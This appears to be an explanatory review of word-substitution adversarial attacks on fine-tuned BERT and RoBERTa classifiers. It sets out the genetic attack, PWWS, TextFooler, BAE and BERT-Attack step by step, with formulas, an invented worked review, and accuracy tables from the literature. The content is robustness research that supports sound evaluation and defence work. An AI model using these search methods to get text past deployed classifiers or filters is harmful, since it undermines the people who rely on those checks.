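# How synonym substitutions fool fine-tuned BERT-style text classifiers

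## Fine-tuned classifiers and the attack defined

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. Since late 2018, the usual way to build one has been to take a language model that has already learned from a large collection of text and train it further on labelled examples of the task. BERT, which researchers at Google released in October 2018, is the best-known model of this kind. Classifiers built on BERT score well on standard test sets, but soon after its release researchers began to document that replacing a few words of a correctly labelled text with supposed synonyms can change the label.

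A search for such replacements is called a word substitution attack, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022. Their results are percentages, which are easy to misread unless the reader knows how the classifier works, what the attacker is allowed to do and what the percentages measure.

### How BERT becomes a classifier

BERT is a stack of layers that turns each piece of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of that piece. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller model, BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million adjustable weights, and a larger one with 24 layers and 340 million.

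Before text reaches the model, a method called WordPiece cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words have their own entries, but WordPiece splits rarer words, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". A synonym attack that swaps a common word for a rare one can therefore replace one piece with three, which changes the input more than a reader would notice.

Pre-training comes before any particular task and needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, and set the model two exercises:

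- Predicting hidden words. The training program picks 15% of the pieces at random. It replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the last 10% alone. The model must then predict the original piece in every picked position. The 80/10/10 split is there because the mask symbol never appears in later use, and the model should not come to depend on it.
- Judging whether one passage follows another. Half of the time the second passage really did come next in the source, and half of the time it comes from somewhere else at random.

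Predicting hidden words teaches a model a lot about which words fit a context, but words that fit the same context are not always synonyms. For example, "superb" and "terrible" are both good guesses after "the acting was".

RoBERTa, the other frequent victim model, has the same architecture as BERT. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), its developers dropped BERT's second training exercise, trained for longer on roughly ten times more data, and varied which words they hid.

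Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained network into a classifier. Every input begins with a special classification token, and the final vector for that token, C, stands for the text as a whole. For a sentence pair, a separator token marks where one sentence ends and the other begins. Devlin and colleagues added a single new layer with a weight matrix W, which has one row per label, and computed the label probabilities as

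softmax(C Wᵀ),

where softmax converts raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. With two labels and the 768-number vectors of BERT-base, the new layer has only 1,536 weights. Training does not stop at that layer, however. It adjusts all 110 million of the old weights as well, usually in a few passes over the labelled data, and Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (Google's specialised processor) for any of their results. Fine-tuning can therefore overwrite some of what pre-training taught, which is one of the proposed explanations for the weakness.

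Much larger generative models can now classify text from a written instruction alone, yet BERT-style classifiers remain in wide use. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, call such encoders "the workhorse of production NLP", although they work for a company that builds them. Encoders are also much cheaper to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer their makers' newest models. On SST-2, a set of short phrases from film reviews, BERT reached 94.5% accuracy at about $8 per million requests. Claude matched that accuracy when given a few examples in its instructions, but cost about $600 per million requests. On full-length film reviews, Claude was ahead by 1.6 points but cost more than sixty times as much as the best encoder.

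The older design is not always more accurate. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), large models took first place more often than the fine-tuned BERT-like model, though it still beat most of them on topic and genre. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) found that text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads from the model-sharing site's leading publishers. For several of those publishers, ready-made sentiment and NLI classifiers account for most downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for use, but the victim models of 2019 are clearly still in use.

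### The tasks and datasets

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" would probably count as positive. The three recurring datasets are IMDB (whole film reviews), MR (single sentences from film reviews) and Yelp (customer reviews). In Yelp, one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive.

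Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying pairs of sentences. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" follows, so the label is entailment. "The man is asleep" contradicts the premise, and "The man is famous" is neutral because it could be true or false given the premise. SNLI takes its pairs from image captions. MultiNLI draws on speech, popular fiction and government reports, and its language is more complex.

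Many of the attack studies also use AG News, in which the classifier sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on all six datasets and on a seventh, of fake news. The results before any attack were as follows.

| Dataset | Labels | Average length in words | BERT's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
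| IMDB | 2 | 215 | 92.2% |
| MR | 2 | 20 | 85.8% |
| Yelp | 2 | 152 | 96.1% |
| AG News | 4 | 43 | 94.6% |
| SNLI | 3 | 8 | 90.7% |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 11 | 83.9% and 84.1% (two test sets) |

The differences in length affect the attack. A long review gives an attacker many words to change, and a reader may not notice ten altered words in 215, but replacing a single word in an eight-word hypothesis can change its meaning.

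### What counts as an adversarial example

Let F be the classifier, x the original text and x′ the altered one. Jin and colleagues, whose attack is called TextFooler, require two things of a valid adversarial example:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

The label must change, and the similarity between the two texts, a number between 0 and 1, must reach a threshold ε that the attacker sets. Studies normally attack only texts that the model labels correctly at first, so F(x) is the right label for x. If x′ means the same as x, then F(x) is also the right label for x′, and the model has made a mistake by changing it.

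The middle step matters most, and the formula does not ensure it. Sim is the output of a program, typically another neural network that turns each text into a vector and compares the two vectors. Jin and colleagues describe a stricter standard in their prose than in their formula. People should give the altered text the same label as the original, judge that it has the same meaning, and find it natural and grammatical. A high value of Sim is evidence for these properties but does not guarantee them, and later researchers dispute how often the altered texts have them.

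Other studies fix the permitted changes in advance. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, write B(x) for the set of all texts that an attack may use in place of x. For word substitution, each word has a substitution set, and B(x) contains every text that results from keeping or replacing each word independently. Defining similarity one word at a time is convenient for a computer but works poorly for words with several meanings. For example, a thesaurus may offer "skinny" for "thin", which works better for a thin person than for a thin plot. Attacks therefore often add constraints, such as requiring the replacement to be the same part of speech or to be plausible in the sentence according to a language model.

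Word substitution differs from two similar kinds of attack. Misspelling attacks change characters, turning "terrible" into "terribel" or "terrib1e". Readers can see the error, a spelling checker may repair it, and the attack works partly because the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence, including its word order, so there is no short list of permitted outputs. Word substitution swaps one real word for another and keeps the text's length and order. Because each position has a finite number of choices, researchers can count them, search them systematically and sometimes prove that none of them changes the label.

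### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much information they need from the victim model, so a result at one level of access is weak evidence of what an attacker with less access could achieve.

An attacker with access to gradients has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change in any word's vector would raise or lower the model's error. One calculation shows which words matter and in which direction to move their vectors. Researchers who attack their own models usually have this access. So does anyone whose target runs a public model without further training, since they can download the same weights.

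An attacker with access only to confidence scores can send in texts and read the probability of each label. This is enough to find the important words by trial. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.98 for a review and falls to 0.71 when the attacker deletes "superb". The drop of 0.27 is the word importance score of "superb". Jin and colleagues assumed this level of access, with no knowledge of the architecture, the weights or the training data.

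In the label-only setting, the attacker sees "positive" but no score. Deleting "superb" will usually return "positive" again, with no sign of whether the model came close to changing its answer. Papers use the term "black-box" both for this setting and for the one with scores, although the attack is far harder with labels only. Fine-tuned encoders compute a probability for every label, which Valdes Gonzalez counts in their favour, but the operator of a real service decides whether users see it.

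### The measures

Three percentages appear throughout the literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly. After-attack accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack. The attack is attempted only on texts that the model labelled correctly at first, and attack success rate is the share of these whose label it changes. The last two percentages have different denominators, so they can rank two models in opposite order. The counts below are invented.

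| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Labels that the attack changes | 720 | 540 |
| Correct after the attack | 180 | 160 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| After-attack accuracy | 18% | 16% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 77% |

Model B looks slightly more robust by attack success rate but slightly less robust by after-attack accuracy, because only the second measure counts its mistakes on the original texts. If the attack tries every correctly labelled text, after-attack accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. A reader who has clean accuracy and one of the other figures can work out the third. This is worth doing when a defence is claimed to lower the success rate, because some defences also make the model worse on ordinary text.

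Papers often also report the share of words the attack replaced and the number of times it queried the model. To save time, many researchers run the attack on a random sample of 1,000 test texts, as Jin and colleagues and Dong and colleagues did.

These figures depend on the attack and its constraints. After-attack accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst permitted substitution, because a better search might succeed on texts where this attack failed. A looser similarity threshold or a longer list of synonyms will lower after-attack accuracy even if the model stays the same.

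### The size of the search

The number of permitted texts is the product of the number of options for each word, so three words with six options each give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions of a sentence. Dong and colleagues report that their substitution sets allow an average of 6¹⁰⁸ (roughly 10⁸⁴) combinations for an IMDB review. For SNLI, where they altered only the hypothesis, the average is 6.5⁴, or about 1,800.

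At a thousand texts a second, a computer could try every version of the average hypothesis in under two seconds. Trying every version of the review would take about 10⁸¹ seconds. An attack on IMDB therefore has to be selective, and much of the difference between attacks lies in how they narrow the search. Exploring small changes still takes little compute. If 108 words have five possible substitutes each, there are only 540 ways to change a single word and about 144,000 ways to change two.

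With so many possible versions, an attack can succeed even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes. A classifier that mislabelled only one version in a billion would still mislabel about 10⁷⁵ versions of that review, and a good search might well find one. A successful attack therefore shows the worst case that the search could reach. It does not show that a writer who happened to prefer a different synonym would often get a different label.

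A successful attack also doesn't show, without further evidence, that the model was wrong. Take the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" and replace "instrument" with "tool", which a thesaurus may list as a synonym. A model that moves from entailment to contradiction has arguably responded to a real change in meaning, yet the attack counts as a success. If readers found an altered meaning in 300 of the 720 texts that fooled Model A, only 420 of the 900 attempts would demonstrate a failure, or 47% instead of 80%. Judging these classifiers therefore requires evidence on whether they fail on texts that keep their meaning or whether the attacks mostly change the meaning.

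## Attack runs with thesauruses and word vectors

An attack that swaps words for synonyms needs a list of synonyms. In 2018 and 2019, researchers took these lists either from a human-compiled thesaurus or from word vectors, by looking up the words closest to a given word. Three attacks from those years, the genetic attack, PWWS and TextFooler, became standard tests. All three need only the victim model's confidence scores. The original experiments with the genetic attack and PWWS used older kinds of network. Those with TextFooler also included BERT, whose accuracy fell below 20% on every dataset tested.

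### Word vectors that separate synonyms from antonyms

Word vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so antonyms often end up as neighbours. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. They include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

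Their remedy, counter-fitting, moves the existing vectors so as to make the sum of three costs as small as possible. Let d be the distance between two vectors, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The costs are:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles
- for each pair of known synonyms, d, which reaches zero only when the vectors point in the same direction
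- for each pair of words that were neighbours originally, max(0, d_new − d_old), which discourages them from drifting apart.

The third loss term preserves most of the linguistic information in the original vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues drew 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs from existing databases for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

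The new list is much better, although "afford" is not a synonym of "expensive". In a second set of vectors, "dinner" and "breakfast" still ranked as more alike than people judged them to be, as did "groom" and "bride". Mrkšić and colleagues wanted the vectors for dialogue systems that help people find restaurants, where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" is a serious error but a loose synonym does little harm. Attacks on classifiers need a stricter standard. Each word also has only one vector, so its neighbours are the same whatever it means in a sentence.

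### The genetic attack

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used one to search for substitutions, with each candidate being a version of the text. The basic step changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and leaving out common articles and prepositions.
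2. Take its eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, and drop any that lie further away than 0.5.
3. Put each remaining word into the sentence, score the results with a language model, and keep the four words that fit best.
4. Query the victim model with each of the four, and keep the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants.

The attack first applies this step to the original text 60 times to make 60 altered versions. If one of them receives the wanted label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the best version unchanged and makes 59 new ones. For each new version, it picks two parents, favouring those that came closer to the wanted label, copies each word from one parent or the other at random, and applies the basic step to the result. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", their child may have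 both. The attack fails if it doesn't get the wanted label within 20 rounds, or if it changes more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in an NLI hypothesis.

Alzantot and colleagues cut IMDB reviews to 100 words. The attack succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. The target model was a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, and it had 90% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Repeating the basic step without combining parents succeeded on only 52% of reviews, so the population search helped considerably under that cap.

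Success on SNLI was lower, at 70%. The attack could change only the hypothesis, and it had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse. The average hypothesis had nine words, so the 25% cap usually allowed at most two changes. In one example, the premise described a runner striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis was that a runner wanted to head for it. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the model's prediction from entailment (86% confidence) to contradiction (43%).

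### PWWS

The probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It pools the synonyms for all of a word's meanings without trying to work out which meaning applies.

Let x be the text, y its correct label and wᵢ the word in position i. The attack tries every synonym of wᵢ and keeps the one that lowers the probability of y the most. Call that synonym wᵢ*. The drop it causes is

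ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ* in place of wᵢ).

The attack also replaces wᵢ with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures that drop, which is the word's saliency:

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown).

The priority of each word combines the two:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ.

The attack then replaces words in descending order of H, each with its chosen synonym, until the label changes.

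The order of replacement depends mostly on how large a drop each synonym causes, and less on saliency than the name suggests. If two words have saliencies of 0.30 and 0.05, one saliency is six times the other, but their softmax weights differ only by a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.28. If the best synonym of the less salient word causes a drop of 0.20 and that of the more salient word a drop of 0.15, the less salient word is still replaced first.

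Ren and colleagues attacked recurrent networks and convolutional networks, which detect short, informative runs of words or characters. On IMDB, replacing 3.8% of the words cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5%. Ordering the words by saliency alone, with the same synonyms, left accuracy at 9.6% and changed 14.4% of the words. The attack did less damage on AG News, where a convolutional network was still 56.7% accurate after 16.8% of the words were changed.

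Several of the published examples need only one swap. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" moved a news item about South Korea from science and technology to world news, which seems to fairly demonstrate a mistake. Another example is much less convincing. The attack replaced a reviewer's 1/10 rating of a film with "7", which is not a synonym, and the model changed its label from negative to positive. The swap probably came from a second rule in the attack, which replaces a name, place or number with the one of the same type that occurs most often in texts with other labels. That rule inserts evidence for the wrong label, so a classifier that responds to it is not clearly at fault.

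Most people who run PWWS today do not use that rule. TextAttack, an open-source library that re-implements published attacks, omits it because the rule requires the whole labelled dataset in advance. The library's version also has no part-of-speech filter or sentence-similarity check.

### TextFooler

TextFooler ranks the words first and only then looks for synonyms, which saves queries. To score a word w, the attack deletes it from the text X and queries the model again. Let Y be the correct label and F_Y the model's probability for it. If the label stays the same without w, the importance of w is

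I = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If the deletion changes the label to another one, Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)].

With only two labels, any fall in one probability is an equal rise in the other, so a word whose deletion changes the label gets exactly double the score it otherwise would. The attack therefore tries to replace these words first.

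After removing function words such as "the" and "when", the attack takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. List up to 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, subject to a minimum cosine similarity.
2. Drop the candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the result with the text before the swap. The similarity score comes from a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Drop candidates that score below a threshold.
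4. Query the victim model with the candidates that are left. If any of them changes the label, use the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stop.
5. If none changes the label, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

This is a greedy search, because the attack makes the best available swap at each word and never goes back to revise it.

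Jin and colleagues give the minimum word similarity in step 1 as 0.7. TextAttack's version of the attack uses 0.5, and its developers say in a comment that the released TextFooler code and some test results indicated this value. If they are right, the published results also used 0.5. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two word vectors, and 0.5 allows 60 degrees, so the lower minimum lets in many more distant "synonyms".

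The two descriptions also differ in other ways. TextAttack allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. Its sentence check covers only a 15-word window and is skipped for shorter texts. The original code omitted a division by π, which made the sentence check much stricter than its nominal threshold of 0.5 implied. TextAttack raises the threshold to 0.84 to reproduce this effect. Studies that report results for "TextFooler" may therefore have used different substitution sets, depending on the code and settings.

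### One review, step by step

The following review, its scores and its lists of candidates are invented. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.94 to the label "positive" for this text:

"It gets off to a slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is moving."

The attack deletes each word in turn. Leaving out the function words, the results are as follows.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance score |
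|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.41 | 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06 |
| moving | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| ending | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| start | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| gets | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Deleting "superb" changes the label to negative, so the second formula applies. The attack starts with that word and finds "excellent", "magnificent", "wondrous", "sumptuous" and "superbly" among its neighbours. The part-of-speech filter drops "superbly" because it is an adverb, and the sentence check drops "sumptuous". The model returns 0.95 for "excellent", 0.90 for "magnificent" and 0.71 for "wondrous". None of these changes the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which has the lowest score, and goes on to "moving".

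Three candidates for "moving" pass the checks. With "wondrous" already in place, the model returns 0.66 for "touching", 0.38 for "shifting" and 0.31 for "relocating". Both "shifting" and "relocating" make the review negative. The attack chooses "shifting" because the sentence encoder places that version closer to the original, even though "relocating" has the lower score. The final text is:

"It gets off to a slow start, but the acting is wondrous and the ending is shifting."

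The attack changed 2 of 17 words using 24 queries: one for the original, 17 for the deletions and six for the candidates. It counts as a success, but "touching" was the only candidate for "moving" with the right meaning, and the model labelled that version correctly.

### How far accuracy fell

The starting accuracies below come from samples, so some differ slightly from those on the full test sets. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also attacked a convolutional and a recurrent network on the same classification datasets. Only the word vectors in these two networks were pre-trained.

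| Dataset | BERT | Words changed (BERT) | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% to 11.5% | 16.7% | 78.0% to 2.8% | 80.7% to 3.1% |
| IMDB | 90.9% to 13.6% | 6.1% | 89.2% to 0.0% | 89.8% to 0.3% |
| Yelp | 97.0% to 6.6% | 13.9% | 93.8% to 1.1% | 96.0% to 2.1% |
| AG News | 94.2% to 12.5% | 22.0% | 91.5% to 1.5% | 91.3% to 3.8% |
| Fake news | 97.8% to 19.3% | 11.7% | 96.7% to 15.9% | 94.0% to 16.4% |

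BERT's figures correspond to attack success rates of about 87% on MR, 85% on IMDB and 93% on Yelp. In a film review of average length, 6.1% of the words is about 13 words.

BERT held up slightly better than the older networks on all five datasets and took more effort to attack. On IMDB, the attack needed an average of 1,134 queries and changed 6.1% of the words for BERT, compared with 524 queries and 3.5% for the convolutional network. Pre-training seems to have given some protection, though the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of BERT's size and design.

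In fake news detection, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake article real. A single after-attack accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone concerned with only one of the two errors.

In NLI, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI and from 85.1% to 9.6% on the MultiNLI test set whose sources match the training data. The success rates were about 96% and 89%. BERT had no clear advantage over two older NLI models, InferSent and ESIM, which ended at 3.5% and 5.1% on SNLI. The attack changed 18.5% of the words in BERT's SNLI examples, or one or two words in a hypothesis of average length, and needed about 60 queries per example.

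### What the choice of words and synonyms contributes

In their most informative ablation, Jin and colleagues tested how much choosing words by importance contributes to the attack. They chose the words to replace at random instead, keeping the share of changed words and the choice of synonyms the same. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% in the full attack.

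When the same share of words is replaced but the words are chosen at random, BERT tolerates most of the swaps. The large drops in accuracy come from finding the few words that a prediction depends on. SNLI is a partial exception, since random swaps still lowered accuracy by 30 points there. A random choice is much more likely to land on an important word when the hypothesis has only eight words.

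*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) qualifies this result with a later experiment, which compared search methods while keeping the permitted substitutions the same. Each attack ran until it succeeded or had no moves left, with no cap on the share of changed words. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT on Yelp for three sources of synonyms, including HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning.

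| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% |
| Random word order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| PWWS order | 35.3% | 58.2% | 95.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% |

When synonyms came from word vectors or WordNet, replacing words in random order worked almost as well as replacing the most important words first. Starting with the important words changes the classifier's label with fewer swaps, but an attack that is allowed to keep swapping will often change the label in either order. Importance scores therefore matter most when the altered text has to stay close to the original.

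The synonym source and the checks used with it made a much larger difference than the search method. With the TextFooler ranking, and the same model and dataset, attack success rose from 34% in the first column to 92% in the last. The 34% is far below the 93% calculated from the original TextFooler figures on Yelp. Yoo and colleagues attacked a different fine-tuned copy of BERT, but their different similarity checks probably account for most of the gap.

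Differences in the permitted swaps also affect the claim that TextFooler is the stronger attack. Jin and colleagues reported 95.8% success on SNLI, against 70.0% for the genetic attack. But the genetic attack had eight candidates per word instead of 50, a cap on changed words and a specific wrong label to reach, while TextFooler could accept any wrong label. Yoo and colleagues similarly objected that the attacks used different language checks. In their own comparison, the genetic attack's real disadvantage was the number of queries it needed, about 5,100 per successful attack with the counter-fitted vectors on Yelp, compared with 189 for the TextFooler ranking.

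The sentence-encoder check had less effect than its place in the algorithm suggests. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The check does stop some very poor swaps. In a comment on animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction" when the check was removed and with "affective" when it was in place. "Affective" is at least an adjective, but it still isn't what the reviewer meant.

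### Whether the examples fool other models

Jin and colleagues also tested each model on the altered texts that had fooled the others. On IMDB, few of the reviews that fooled one model also fooled another. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, about the same as its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The convolutional and recurrent networks correctly labelled 84.1% and 85.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, about five points below their usual accuracy.

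Examples transferred much more often on SNLI. InferSent and ESIM correctly labelled 58.2% and 54.6% of the pairs that had fooled BERT, compared with 84.3% and 86.5% of unaltered pairs.

An attacker targeting a classifier of long reviews therefore needs to query that classifier, because examples made against another model transfer poorly. For short sentence pairs, a substitute model would be of some use, since more than 40% of the examples made against BERT also fooled each of the other models. Jin and colleagues concluded that examples made against the most accurate model transfer best, but their figures are mixed. On IMDB, the convolutional network made more mistakes on examples made against the recurrent network than on those made against BERT.

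The transfer results are also indirect evidence about meaning. The other models usually kept their original labels, although they should have changed them if the swaps had turned positive reviews into negative ones. This suggests that the altered reviews still contained plenty of evidence for the original sentiment. The same argument does not show that the swaps in the SNLI examples preserved meaning. Several models may fail on the same pair because they share a weakness or because the swap changed the relation between the sentences, and transfer rates are not enough to tell which.

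### What a successful run establishes

A successful run proves that at least one combination of permitted swaps changes the model's label. Anyone can confirm this by running the same model on the altered text. The result also holds for any larger substitution set that contains those swaps, but not necessarily for a smaller one, such as a set limited to synonyms that suit the sentence.

An attack run cannot show that the substituted text kept its meaning. Jin and colleagues described three kinds of error in their own examples, including synonyms for the wrong sense of a word and broken grammar. The first kind turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and the second replaced "biking" with "motorcycle".

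The third kind of error matters especially for NLI. If the premise is about a kid in a red hat who is running, the hypothesis "a kid is running" follows from it. Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis makes the correct label neutral, while the same swap in a film review would leave the sentiment unchanged. BERT's 4.0% on SNLI is therefore harder to interpret than its 13.6% on IMDB, though it is more dramatic. The people Jin and colleagues asked to rate a sample of the altered texts mostly approved of them, but the automatic results do not depend on those ratings.

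### Use as test attacks in 2026

Researchers still use all three attacks, mainly to test defences and to compare new attacks with old ones. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of altered texts and tests it on successful attacks against fine-tuned BERT, made with TextAttack's versions of TextFooler, PWWS and two other methods. The detector uses a network pre-trained to spot replaced words. It masks the five most suspicious pieces of a text and checks whether the BERT classifier's confidence shifts. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered AG News items, it caught 97.5% of the TextFooler examples and 98.1% of the PWWS examples.

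These detection rates suggest that many of the substitutes look out of place, at least to a network with that training. Some would look just as odd to a reader, such as "hoax battalion leiter", which replaced "fraud squad chief" in one news item.

*S-GBT* (2026) also uses the genetic attack and PWWS to test a defence for convolutional and recurrent networks. New versions of the genetic attack continue to appear. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, kept the counter-fitted vectors but hid the word to be replaced and looked for words that fit the gap. In their best case, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older BERT-based attack lowered it to 27.6%. However, their attack changed almost twice as many words and sets no minimum for similarity of meaning. In the example they use to explain the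 method, "green grapes" becomes "green apples".

Other studies have used TextFooler on data very different from reviews and news. *ZeroGAR* (2026) uses it as the main word-level attack on models that classify the nodes of a network from their text and connections. *WADBERT* (2026) tries five methods against a detector of attacks on websites, and TextFooler had the lowest success rate. Since it isn't obvious what counts as a synonym in a web request, that result may be due as much to a poor fit between TextFooler and the data as to the strength of the detector.

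Some recent evaluations no longer rely on the raw success rate alone. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for automated decision models, also reports a label-consistent success rate, which counts an altered text only if it passes a check that the original label still applies. On one of its datasets, TextFooler had a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, but a substantially lower label-consistent rate.

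## Attack runs with language models, gradients and wider searches

A thesaurus or a set of word vectors offers the same replacements for a word in every sentence. In 2020, two groups of researchers used BERT itself to propose replacements that fit the context. Others used the victim model's gradients to make fewer queries, or searched through more combinations of swaps. Their reported success rates against fine-tuned BERT range from below 1% to 98.5%, and much of that range is due to the rules of the attack rather than the classifier.

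### Replacements proposed by a masked language model

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) addresses a weakness of fixed word lists, which ignore the rest of the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", word vectors may give "broke" as a replacement for "poor", while a model that reads the whole sentence can give "terrible". Like TextFooler, the attack ranks words by the effect of deleting each one. It then replaces the target word with a mask symbol and takes BERT's 50 most likely words for the gap as candidates.

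Masking a word also hides its meaning, so BERT may well predict "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore drops predicted words that are a different part of speech from the original, and texts whose Universal Sentence Encoder similarity to the original is below 0.8. For sentiment analysis, it also uses counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms.

BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, introduced at about the same time, leaves the original word visible. If BERT sees "I like the" followed by a gap, it has no way to know whether the missing word was "cat" or "dog". If it sees "I like the cat", its other guesses for the last position should stay closer to "cat". The attack works as follows:

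1. Mask each word in turn and record how far the victim model's raw score for the correct label falls. Keep only a set share of the words, those with the largest falls.
2. Run the unaltered text through BERT once, and take the K most likely pieces at every position.
3. Take the important words in order. Remove function words from the proposals for each and, in sentiment analysis, remove antonyms listed in a dictionary.
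4. Try the remaining proposals greedily, as TextFooler does, but stop at the first one that changes the label.

Step 2 needs extra work for rare words, because BERT predicts pieces of words. If the tokenizer cuts "unwatchable" into three pieces and K is 48, there are 48³ = 110,592 ways to combine the predictions. BERT-Attack joins the pieces back into words, uses BERT to calculate each combination's perplexity (a measure of how improbable it is), and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. When Li and colleagues skipped all words with several pieces, BERT's after-attack accuracy rose only from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MultiNLI premises, so most of the damage came from swapping common words.

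Neither safeguard blocks every antonym. A dictionary filter excludes only the pairs listed in the dictionary, and BERT-Attack uses this filter only for sentiment analysis. In NLI, the attack has no specific check against replacing "asleep" with "awake", which would usually change the correct label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some proposed substitutes are antonyms or unrelated words.

### Results on sentiment analysis and NLI

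Li and colleagues attacked the same 1,000-text samples that Jin and colleagues used. For NLI, they attacked the hypothesis and the premise separately. The accuracies below are for fine-tuned BERT-base, and the last two columns are for BERT-Attack.

| Dataset | Before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
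| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| SNLI, premise | 89.4% | 20.8% | 16.1% | 9.3% | 30 |
| MultiNLI, hypothesis | 85.1% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 |
| MultiNLI, premise | 85.1% | 25.3% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 44 |

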